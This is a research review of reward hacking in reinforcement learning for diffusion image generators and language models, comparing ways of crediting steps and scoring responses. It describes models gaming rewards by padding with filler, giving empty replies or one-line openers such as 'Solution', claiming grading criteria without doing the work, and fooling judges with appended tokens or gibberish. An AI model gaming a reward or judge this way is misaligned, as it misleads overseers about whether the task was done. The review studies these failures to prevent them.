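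Suppose two pictures, A and B, each start with a predicted score of 0.2 and take four denoising steps. A's second step lowers its score, and its third step reverses the drop. The method turns each step's gain in score into an advantage by subtracting the mean of all eight gains (0.1) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.15).

| Step | A: score after step | A: gain | A: advantage | B: score after step | B: gain | B: advantage |
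|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +1.33 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −2.00 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +1.33 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 |

Flow-GRPO uses only the final scores, 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. It gives every step of A an advantage of +1, including the harmful second step, and every step of B −1, including the three that raised the score. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO discourages A's second step and does not discourage B's useful steps.

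The drawback is that each step gets credit only for its immediate effect. A's second step might have cleared a space for lettering that the third step then added. If credit included later gains, the second step would earn +0.2, because the picture's score rose from 0.5 before that step to 0.7 at the end. Savani and colleagues tried giving steps partial credit for later gains, but found no significant improvement. They cite a theoretical result that maximizing immediate gains comes close to the best outcome under certain conditions, such as diminishing returns, but they did not verify that their rewards meet those conditions.

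More precise credit could also make hacking worse. If a late step raises the score by making skin glossier, its gain is positive and the method reinforces that specific step, whereas Flow-GRPO would spread the same credit over the whole process. In practice, gains were largest in the early steps and shrank toward the end, so late steps usually received small advantages. Savani and colleagues also tried normalizing the gains separately at each step, which removes this emphasis on early steps. Learning slowed, but the final reward was similar.

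### Faster learning without a direct test of hacking

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needed two to three times fewer training iterations than Flow-GRPO to reach a given reward. Each iteration took longer, so total time fell by 20 to 40 percent. In a 400-hour run with GenEval as the proxy reward, it scored 0.87 on GenEval, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. Other Flow-GRPO runs have reached about 0.95, so this result shows faster learning. It is little evidence about hacking, because the score is the proxy itself.

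When PickScore was the reward, GenEval could serve as a separate measure. With guidance, a common setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. Without guidance, both scored 0.60. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO's faster learning therefore didn't make object counts or positions less accurate. But GenEval doesn't check for the oversaturated colours or overly smooth surfaces that preference rewards can encourage. Savani and colleagues looked for artifacts only in example pictures and did not compare quality at equal PickScores.

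### Dividing the final reward by similarity

Another way to credit steps is to measure how much closer each one brings the noisy picture to the finished one. Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Step-level Reward for Free in RL-based T2I Diffusion Model Fine-tuning*, measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They average it over windows of five steps to reduce fluctuations, then divide the final reward among the windows in proportion to each one's increase in similarity. The method needs no extra network and doesn't score unfinished pictures.

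With an aesthetic reward, the generator scored 7.58, compared with 7.30 for TDPO, 7.11 for DDPO and 6.97 when the reward was divided equally among the steps. On new prompts, the scores were 7.41, 7.27, 6.83 and 6.77. The new prompts test whether the improvement carries over to other subjects, but the scores still come from the reward used in training. Liao and colleagues also trained models on PickScore and ImageReward and evaluated them with other rewards. Their method had most of the best scores, which is some evidence against severe hacking.

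They also present a proof that dividing the reward this way doesn't change which generator is optimal. The proof relies on a theorem that requires a quantity to depend only on the current state, but theirs also depends on the finished picture, so it's doubtful that the theorem applies. Even if it does, preserving the optimum doesn't prevent hacking, because the method still leads toward a hacked picture if the proxy scores that picture highest.

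*Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses increases in similarity, but as part of a method for training on several rewards at once. The method, Objective-aware Trajectory Credit Assignment (OTCA), multiplies each step's share by a weighted combination of the picture's advantages under the different rewards. It chooses the weights partly to keep the square of the combined advantage small. If a picture has an advantage of +1 for visual quality and −1 for matching the prompt, equal weights cancel them out and there is no update. If the advantages are +2 and +0.5, all the weight goes to the smaller one.

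This should make exploiting a single reward less effective, although it would not protect against a bias that the rewards share. A second term partly offsets the caution by favouring a larger combined advantage for pictures that score well overall. Li and colleagues report consistent improvements in image and video quality. Their formula varies the weights on the rewards between pictures but not between steps, so any protection from combining rewards is separate from the step-level credit.

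Similarity may reveal more about the noise schedule than about the quality of each step. In a flow-matching model, a picture at noise level k is a mixture of (1 − k) parts finished picture and k parts noise. If the picture and the noise are unrelated and equally large, the similarity is

(1 − k) / √((1 − k)² + k²).

Over four equal steps from k = 1 to k = 0, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.71, 0.95 and 1. The steps' shares are therefore about 32, 39, 24 and 5 percent, whatever the picture shows and however good it is. This means a similarity-based reward can act much like a fixed discount on late steps. To find out whether measuring each picture adds anything, Liao and colleagues would have needed to compare their method with a fixed schedule that had the same average shares.

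### Reward models on unfamiliar pictures

Methods that score predicted images use the reward model on images it wasn't built for. Reward models learn mostly from finished images, but a prediction from a very noisy image is blurred. Xu and colleagues found, for example, that ImageReward's scores become useful only late in denoising.

Liao and colleagues tested this kind of scoring as an alternative to similarity. The generator reached an aesthetic score of 6.68 when they divided the reward among steps according to a reward model's scores for predicted images, and 7.10 when they did not divide it. They attribute the lower result to unreliable scores for low-quality intermediate images. The experiment shows that bad scores can slow learning, but it doesn't show that the generator exploited them.

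Critics can avoid part of this problem because they learn from the rewards of finished pictures. If a reward model scores blurred pictures too highly, a critic can learn to correct for it. Liang and colleagues avoid reconstructed pictures altogether. They turn a copy of the image generator into a critic that predicts the final reward directly from the noisy picture, the kind of input the generator was trained on.

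They compared this critic with critics built from three models that normally take finished images as input. The table shows Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on HPSv2.1, the training reward.

| Source of step credit | HPSv2.1 (proxy) |
|---|---|
| Critic built from CLIP | 0.332 |
| Critic built from HPSv2.1 | 0.350 |
| Critic built from BLIP | 0.361 |
| No critic (GRPO) | 0.378 |
| Critic built from the generator | 0.391 |

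All three image-based critics did worse than GRPO, which gives every step the same credit. Even the model that provided the reward was a poor critic of unfinished images.

The generator-based critic did not prevent reward hacking. Liang and colleagues used it to train the GenEval models that left out backgrounds. GenEval does not reward backgrounds, so a critic that predicts its scores accurately would not encourage them either.

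Scoring each step could also let training exploit the reward model's errors on blurred pictures. If the model is biased toward smooth images, it may score a blurred prediction too highly. The next step, which adds real texture, would then have a negative gain, and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO would discourage it.

The risk is greater for a method that rewards the predicted scores themselves. In *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) score a one-step prediction after every denoising step. Each step's value is its own score plus the discounted sum of all later scores. They chose a sum so that training wouldn't raise one step's score at the expense of later ones.

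Suppose two pictures both finish with a score of 0.7, but the predictions made at each step score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 for one and 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the other. Without discounting, the first step is credited with a total of 2.5 for the first picture and 1.7 for the second, although the results are equally good. The generator could get more reward by settling early on a simple layout that is easy to predict and score. The experiments don't show whether generators learn to do this, but this way of raising the reward doesn't exist when training uses only the final score.

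### Held-out quality measures

Shao and colleagues also provide the best test of whether step rewards reduce hacking. Their method, VGPO, changes Flow-GRPO in two ways. It gives each denoising step its own reward, and it adds a multiple of the picture's absolute value to the picture's advantage so that training doesn't depend entirely on differences within a group. They tested each change separately on text rendering, without a KL penalty, and measured the quality of pictures from a different set of prompts. DeQA is a model that rates visual quality.

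| Training method | Text accuracy (proxy) | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.59 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.07 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 2.82 |
| With step rewards | 0.94 | 3.86 | 5.10 | 0.73 | 21.98 | 2.92 |
| With absolute values | 0.94 | 3.88 | 5.21 | 0.86 | 22.27 | 3.02 |
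| With both (VGPO) | 0.95 | 3.98 | 5.33 | 0.90 | 22.17 | 3.07 |

Step rewards recovered about half of the loss in DeQA and ImageReward, 40 percent in UnifiedReward and a third in PickScore. The aesthetic score fell slightly further. Text accuracy was almost the same as with Flow-GRPO, so slower learning can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that step rewards can reduce hacking in this setting, although all five quality measures are learned models and may make the same errors.

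Adding absolute values, which doesn't require scoring unfinished pictures, did at least as well on every measure and much better on most. According to Shao and colleagues, the main benefit of step rewards was faster learning.

The improvement from step rewards may have come partly from weighting early steps more heavily. VGPO weights each step's update by the step's value, which adds up the scores from that step onward, so early steps tend to get more weight. With ten steps, equal scores and a discount of 0.9, the first step would get 6.5 times the weight of the last. The experiment didn't test this weighting without step rewards.

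When Shao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the difference between Flow-GRPO and VGPO nearly disappeared. On text rendering, Flow-GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.92, a DeQA score of 4.06 and an ImageReward score of 0.95, while VGPO reached 0.94, 4.08 and 0.98. The penalty had already prevented most of the damage that step rewards might have reduced.

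## Which reasoning steps get exploited when every step is scored?

A partly written solution is easier to score than an unfinished picture, because each step stays on the page. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a language model's reasoning. Which steps the language model learns to exploit depends heavily on how training combines those scores. Adding them up rewards extra steps, whether they are plans that never lead to a calculation or filler after the answer. Crediting only the worst step removes that incentive, but two groups found in 2026 that it favours responses that stop after one safe opening sentence.

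### How a process reward model scores a step

A PRM reads the question and the steps so far, then scores the newest step. Researchers first have to decide what counts as a step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step wherever the model leaves a blank line.

A score's meaning depends on the labels in the PRM's training data. In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish correctness labels, which record whether a step is right, from value labels, which estimate how likely the step is to lead to a right answer. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset of mathematical solutions, people judged the correctness of each step. Automatic labelling is cheaper. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled its last step correct if any attempt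 reached the right answer. Under this rule, a step that contributes nothing still counts as correct if the model can solve the problem afterwards.

PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions. When Cheng and colleagues' PRM chose one of 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH benchmark, its choices were right 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for choosing the most common answer.

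PRMs have a poorer record as training rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. Liu and colleagues conclude that scoring only the outcome can work better in reinforcement learning, because step scores are noisier and can lead to severe reward hacking.

Cheng and colleagues blame a mismatch in how step scores are combined. Developers who choose among finished solutions usually judge each one by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning adds up the scores.

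### Why adding up the scores favours planning

Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own score plus the discounted scores of all later steps. This total is called the return:

return at step t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …,

where r is a step's score and γ is the discount.

Suppose a model spends three steps restating a problem and planning, makes a calculation error in the fourth, and finishes with a mediocre fifth. The PRM scores the steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2. Without a discount (γ = 1), the returns are 2.1, 1.2, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.2. The solution is wrong, but all three planning steps have positive returns, while the calculation has a negative one. Training subtracts a baseline from these returns, but the first planning step still gets the most credit. The model can increase its return by planning more and calculating less.

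A discount of 0.5 changes the returns to about 1.49, 1.18, 0.55, −0.70 and 0.20. The first step now gets less credit, but the third gets more because the discount shrinks the penalty it receives for the later error. Discounting doesn't stop training from reinforcing plans that don't help solve the problem, since each planning step would keep its score of 0.9 even with γ = 0. It does limit the gain from padding. With γ = 0.5 and a maximum score of 1, no return can exceed 2, however many steps the model adds.

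Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real nine-step response that attempts to rotate a complex number. The three thinking steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The fourth step, which began the solution, scored 0.90 but received a credit of −0.17 because of errors in later steps.

### Filler and repetition

Gao, Xu and colleagues also added up step scores, but their model instead lengthened its solutions with many short, useless steps, some of them just a single word or an emoji. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with a PRM and a separate reward for correct answers. In one response, "Step ready" scored 0.12 and a step with only an emoji scored 0.20, but the total return reached 146. After one pass through the training problems, accuracy on MATH had fallen from 24.9 to 11.2 percent.

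The range of the scores probably explains the difference. Cheng and colleagues' PRM gives negative scores to steps it rates as wrong, so calculating is riskier than planning, which is safe, and this encourages exploitation in the opening steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues' PRM never scores below zero, so even a poorly rated step adds to the total. This encourages exploitation wherever the model can add text, which in this example was after the solution.

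Repetition has since appeared in other settings. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained to critique other responses repeated identical critiques late in training. The model received a process reward for critiques that matched human ones, and this reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then made the scoring program check for repeated arguments first.

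*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its reward function subtracts 0.3 when a response goes in circles without reaching the answer. A correct final answer always earns the full reward, regardless of how the process reward model scores the steps.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If step w has the lowest score in the response, the min-form return is

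- the lowest score, r_w, for every step up to and including w;
- 0 for every step after w.

The reasoning is that the earlier steps led the model to its worst step, while the later steps can't change the minimum score. In the five-step example, the first four steps each get −0.8 and the last gets 0, so training now discourages the plan as well as the error it led to.

PURE doesn't calculate the minimum directly. It rescales each score as

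r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / (the sum of exp(−r_j/T) over all steps),

and then adds up the rescaled scores without a discount. The exponential gives low scores more weight, and the temperature T sets how much more. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the error in the example gets over 99.9 percent of the weight, so the returns are almost exactly the min-form ones. At T = 1 it gets only 52 percent, and the returns are about −0.12, −0.21, −0.29, −0.38 and 0.04. Because only the scores change, developers can leave the rest of their training code as it is.

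A soft minimum may also be safer than a strict one. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use a similar weighting, but to train a PRM when only the final answers have labels. They first judged each solution strictly by its most suspicious step, and the PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the end of a solution. Spreading some weight over the other steps solved this.

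The min-form return can't exceed the highest possible step score, so a model can no longer raise it by padding the response. It also gives early steps more influence than late ones. The first step always receives the minimum, but the last receives it only if it is the worst step. If each step in a ten-step response were equally likely to be the worst, the last would get credit in one response out of ten. In a correct solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, the first two steps get 0.7 and the last, which states the answer, gets nothing despite having the highest score.

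### Summed and min-form training compared

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, on about 8,000 MATH problems. Some runs used only process rewards, some only verifiable rewards, and some both, with verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests.

| Rewards | Credit | Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
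| None (original model) | None | None | 39.5% |
| Process | Summed | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Process and some verifiable | Summed | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Process | Min-form | Hacked at about step 270 | 49.3% |
| Verifiable | One reward per response | Stable | 48.3% |
| Process and some verifiable | Min-form | Stable | 53.3% |

The collapse is strong evidence against adding up these scores, since the min-form runs used the same PRM and starting model. Min-form training with process rewards also matched the accuracy of training with verifiable rewards on MATH-500, one of the five tests, in about 30 percent as many steps.

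The differences between the three successful runs are less certain. The paper gives an average of 49.3 percent for min-form process rewards alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3 percent, the same as for verifiable rewards. The third run averages 53.3 percent, and almost all of that gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 percent, or nine more problems. On the other four tests, the average rose only from 45.4 to 46.0 percent. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version of each model, which tends to exaggerate accuracy on small tests.

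Adding the verifiable rewards helped two other models less, raising average accuracy from 45.6 to 47.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.3 to 43.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

The min-form return delayed hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments that used only process rewards.

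### Thinking, one giant step and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking. Summing credit across steps encourages the first, thinking without solving. Asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven titled steps about which identities to apply. In the last step, it told the reader to add up the results, but it had never calculated any. Such a response contains few errors for an error-checking PRM to penalize.

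In the second kind, the model writes its whole solution as one step. This happened because an early version of PURE subtracted a baseline, the average step reward of the other responses, from every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and the rescaled scores in each of two responses add up to 0.8. A response with two steps keeps a total of 0.6, but one with ten steps drops to −0.2. The model therefore learned to stop leaving blank lines between steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token. The credit assignment was at fault, much as it was when an inaccurate value model shortened the model's responses in Yuan and colleagues' work.

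The third kind is an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". Training with process rewards alone usually ended in replies like these. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a sentence must get the same score whether it opens a complete solution or stands alone. The score can reflect that the sentence contains no mistake, but not that the model is about to stop.

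Min-form credit gives the model more to gain from this blind spot. If each step independently has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a low score, a ten-step response has only about a 60 percent chance of containing no low-scoring step. The model therefore gains by leaving out risky steps, whereas under summed credit it gains by adding safe ones. Under min-form credit, the safest response may contain no mathematics at all.

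### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues had earlier proposed two other ways to stop padding from paying. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

clipped score = min(r − η, 0).

Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps cost something, so the model can't profit from adding steps.

Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one, r_k − r_(k+1), except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero. When training adds up these differences from step k onward, only r_k remains, so each step except the last gets its own score plus the reward for a correct answer, and no credit for the scores of later steps. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 for the process rewards and 1 for the final answer.

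The table applies each rule to the five-step example, with a Clip threshold of 0.5. The answer is wrong, so the reward for correctness is zero.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (error) | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sum, discount of 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.18 | 0.55 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| Min-form | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Clip | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
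| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |

Clip works much like the min-form return, but it sums the penalties for all bad steps instead of counting only the worst. Delta prevents later filler from raising the credit of earlier steps, but it still gives the empty plan a positive return. It relies on the reward for correct answers to make the model solve the problem, and Gao, Xu and colleagues gave that reward five times the weight of the process reward. Applying Clip and then Delta gives the empty plan no credit and penalizes only the error.

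They compared the rules by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and testing it on MATH. In the first column of results, the model always chose the most likely next token, and in the second it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Most likely tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answers and summed process scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
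| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta each prevented the collapse. Two simpler remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, looked less promising. When Gao, Xu and colleagues padded solutions with nonsense or repeated steps, neither remedy reliably ranked the original solution above the padded one.

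It is less clear that the repaired process rewards teach the model anything new. Across six models, adding them to the reward for correct answers changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when the model always chose the most likely next token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when the model sampled its tokens. Most of the improvement over the original models came from rewarding correct answers.

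Clip, like min-form credit, creates an incentive to write fewer steps. But Gao, Xu and colleagues also rewarded correct answers on every problem, and an empty reply would always miss that larger reward. In PURE's combined runs, nine out of ten problems had no reward for a correct answer.

### Min-form credit under test in 2026

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They used PURE's code and ran each experiment three times, with two PRMs built from the same language model. They trained one on the human labels in PRM800K, and the other to locate errors in the same solutions without those labels, using the probabilities that the language model itself assigned to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

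| Model in training | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 updates | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred updates | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked after about 30 updates | Hacked after about 100 updates |

With a PRM trained on human labels, min-form training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed far sooner than the 270 steps that Cheng and colleagues reported. Every model that used this PRM still hacked the reward when verifiable rewards were added for a tenth of the problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so sooner than it had without them.

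The learning rate may explain part of this, because Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the rate that Cheng and colleagues used for process rewards alone. But both groups used the same rate when they added verifiable rewards, so the rate can't explain why the combination worked in only one of the studies. The PRMs also differed, since Gadetsky and colleagues built theirs from a larger, general-purpose model. Whatever the cause, min-form credit with 10 percent verifiable rewards isn't a dependable safeguard.

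The results also count against Cheng and colleagues' view that hacking is inevitable with process rewards alone. Both mathematics models completed all 532 updates when trained with the PRM without labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 82.9 percent on MATH-500, compared with 80.1 percent when trained on verifiable rewards.

When models did hack the reward, their behaviour depended on the PRM. With the PRM trained on human labels, they wrote empty or nearly empty replies, which scored about 0.65. With the PRM trained without labels, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked to find c in the equation of a parabola, it wrote only that it would start with the two given points, and scored 0.98. Both tricks exploit the beginning of the response and work because the PRM doesn't account for the lack of any further steps.

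To find out why the behaviour differed, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM in the ordinary supervised way, but on labels from the second PRM. With this PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote complete solutions as one long step instead of giving empty replies. In the example they show, the answer was correct. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the PRM's training labels than on its training method. The result also shows that these one-step solutions can appear even with PURE's corrected baseline.

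*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler exploit, in which a model learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest. Its reward was the lowest step score from a process reward model (PRM) designed to detect the first error. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero.

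This experiment tests the minimum as a reward, but not PURE's way of dividing credit among steps. Tiwari and colleagues gave the minimum to the whole response and trained with GRPO, so every token received the same advantage. The problems were also so hard that the model had almost no correct solutions to learn from. A stronger model might have found real solutions before it discovered the empty sentence.

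A second PRM in the same study, which estimates the chance of eventual success, led the model to exploit the other end of the response. Tiwari and colleagues used only this PRM's score for the last step as the reward. The model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning, and its reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent.

Another model then rephrased these solutions without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average reward on new problems from 0.64 to 0.47. The original model's solutions averaged 0.25, so about 43 percent of the gain in reward had come from wording. The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their scoring rule, so we can't tell which determined where the model exploited the reward.

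### Scores that take the outcome into account

A PRM might resist these tricks better if its step scores were tied to the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h(t), the chance that step t puts the solution beyond recovery, given that all earlier steps were sound. The step's reward is

log(1 − h(t)),

and the sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. If three steps each have a 2 percent risk and a fourth has a 90 percent risk, that chance is 0.98³ × 0.1, or about 9 percent.

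In Zhang, Shan and colleagues' method, no step can earn a positive reward, so padding can't raise the total reward. The penalty for a fatal step reaches every step before it, as in PURE. They report that the method matched training on verifiable rewards, while with other reward models the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. But a short response also collects few penalties, so the method can resist empty replies only if its reward model has learned to give them a low chance of success.

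Cheng and colleagues suggested generative PRMs, which write out their own reasoning before scoring a step. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that training with such a PRM raised a model's average score on three mathematics tests from 29.7 percent to 41.1 percent, compared with 38 percent for verifiable rewards. Random rewards produced no improvement. The gain in accuracy makes severe hacking unlikely in that run, but the experiment doesn't show whether a generative PRM would resist hacking over longer training.

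Models can also exploit checks on final answers, because a checker doesn't assess how the model reached them. In another run, Cheng and colleagues combined verifiable rewards with process rewards twice the usual size. From step 361, some responses that the checker marked correct were long and highly repetitive, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses helped little, because the model began to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

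Another option is to use process rewards only at the start. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned video editing from both process and outcome rewards. When the weight on the process reward was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools and gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, much like the models that planned without solving.

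Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on outcomes alone. It also reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than it did with a fixed weight, even though the later updates no longer rewarded those behaviors directly.

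## At what point in a response does a language model's reward hacking appear?

Models trained with process reward models have exploited the reward at both the start and the end of a response. When a single score covers the whole response, the evidence doesn't point to any one position. Short openers can fool a judge, but the experiments showing this used the opener as the entire response. Some hacks are visible only in the final answer, although the model could have earned the reward much earlier in its reasoning. Agents on long tasks often start cheating late, after repeated failures, but this varies between models and tasks.

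### Why the ending is a natural suspect

A typical reward model produces a number at every token of a response, but its training uses only the number at the last token. As Nikulkov (2026) explains in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the usual method takes pairs of responses in which one is known to be better and minimizes

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where r is the output at the final token and σ converts the difference into a probability. Nothing in this formula gives the earlier outputs a meaning. Nikulkov used seven standard reward models to pick the better of two responses. Their final outputs were right 84 to 94 percent of the time, while their outputs halfway through were right only 48 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

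The output at the last token takes every earlier token into account, so the score doesn't necessarily depend mainly on the ending. Nikulkov also trained reward models whose output at each token predicts the final score. The best one picked the better response 88.9 percent of the time from the first halves alone, and 93.6 percent of the time from the full responses. The first half of an ordinary response therefore contains most of the information a reward model needs. The last few tokens might still be the easiest for a language model to exploit during training.

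Answer checkers depend more on the end of a response, since they are meant to ignore the reasoning before it, but some also accept answers that appear earlier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a faulty mathematics checker that accepted 83 percent of incorrect responses, many of them because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer. A strict version accepted no incorrect responses. A model trained with the faulty checker could earn the reward by listing many possible answers in the middle of its reasoning.

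### Evidence about endings

Text added to the end of a wrong answer can lead a judge model to accept it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verification, reports that realistic appended tokens made judges built on Llama models accept 27.5 to 58 percent of wrong answers, while judges built on Qwen and Gemma models accepted at most 23 percent. Tokens found by searching a judge's own output distribution raised the rate above 90 percent in most cases, though the review treats this as an upper bound. These attacks show that an ending can be exploited, but not that models usually learn to exploit it during training.

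Developers suspect that reward hacking appears at both the beginning and the end of a response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to look for tricks in high-scoring responses, and the model's instructions list "formulaic openers and closers" among the typical patterns.

Other tricks have no fixed place. For example, a model can claim to have met the grading criteria in an introduction, a heading or a closing note. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored responses to science questions against a list of criteria, and one model learned to make such claims without providing the required content. After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged 75 percent of its responses. When the judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830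 to 0.404, so the claims accounted for about half the score.

The closest thing to a test of a response's ending is an attack on reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. The language model writes ordinary text, but a fixed rule converts each token into a different one before the reward model scores the text. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever gibberish scores well. With one such rule, the gibberish averaged 33.6, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens.

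Zhang and colleagues then scored shortened versions of the gibberish. Those of up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 answers, but at the full 2,048 tokens the score jumped from about 7 to more than 30. The last eighth of the text was therefore necessary for the attack, but it may work only after the particular tokens that precede it. Attaching the same ending to ordinary answers would test whether it raises the score by itself. The experiment covered only one reward model and one conversion rule, with no KL penalty.

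No published experiment seems to edit, remove or retrain only the endings of ordinary responses from a hacked model. The claim that hacking concentrates in the final tokens therefore rests on indirect evidence from how scorers work and from attacks against them.

### Openers that win credit by themselves

The best-known evidence about reward hacking in a response's opening words began with a failed training run, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The run used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the responses of the language model being trained. The judge received the question, the response and a reference answer, and marked the response correct or incorrect. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and then stop, and the judge kept marking these responses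 correct.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses to a range of judges, using questions from five sets of reasoning problems. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers, including "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often some of the judges wrongly accepted these responses, none of which should have been accepted.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one problem set |
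|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge with added openers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier. Larger judges weren't safer, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses far more often than the 7B version. Reasoning before deciding didn't reliably help either. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, reasoning combined with a majority vote raised the 7B judge's error rate from 12.8 to 87.6 percent.

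Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions was more effective, reducing the 72B judge's error rate on GSM8K from 87.6 percent to zero. Perhaps the judge had been checking whether the reference answer fitted the question instead of whether the response contained that answer. But on a set of more open-ended questions, the error rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

The last row of the table shows the main repair. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 new responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples for the judge. None of the added sentences matched the ten test responses. The repaired judge still agreed with human graders about as often as the judge trained without the added sentences.

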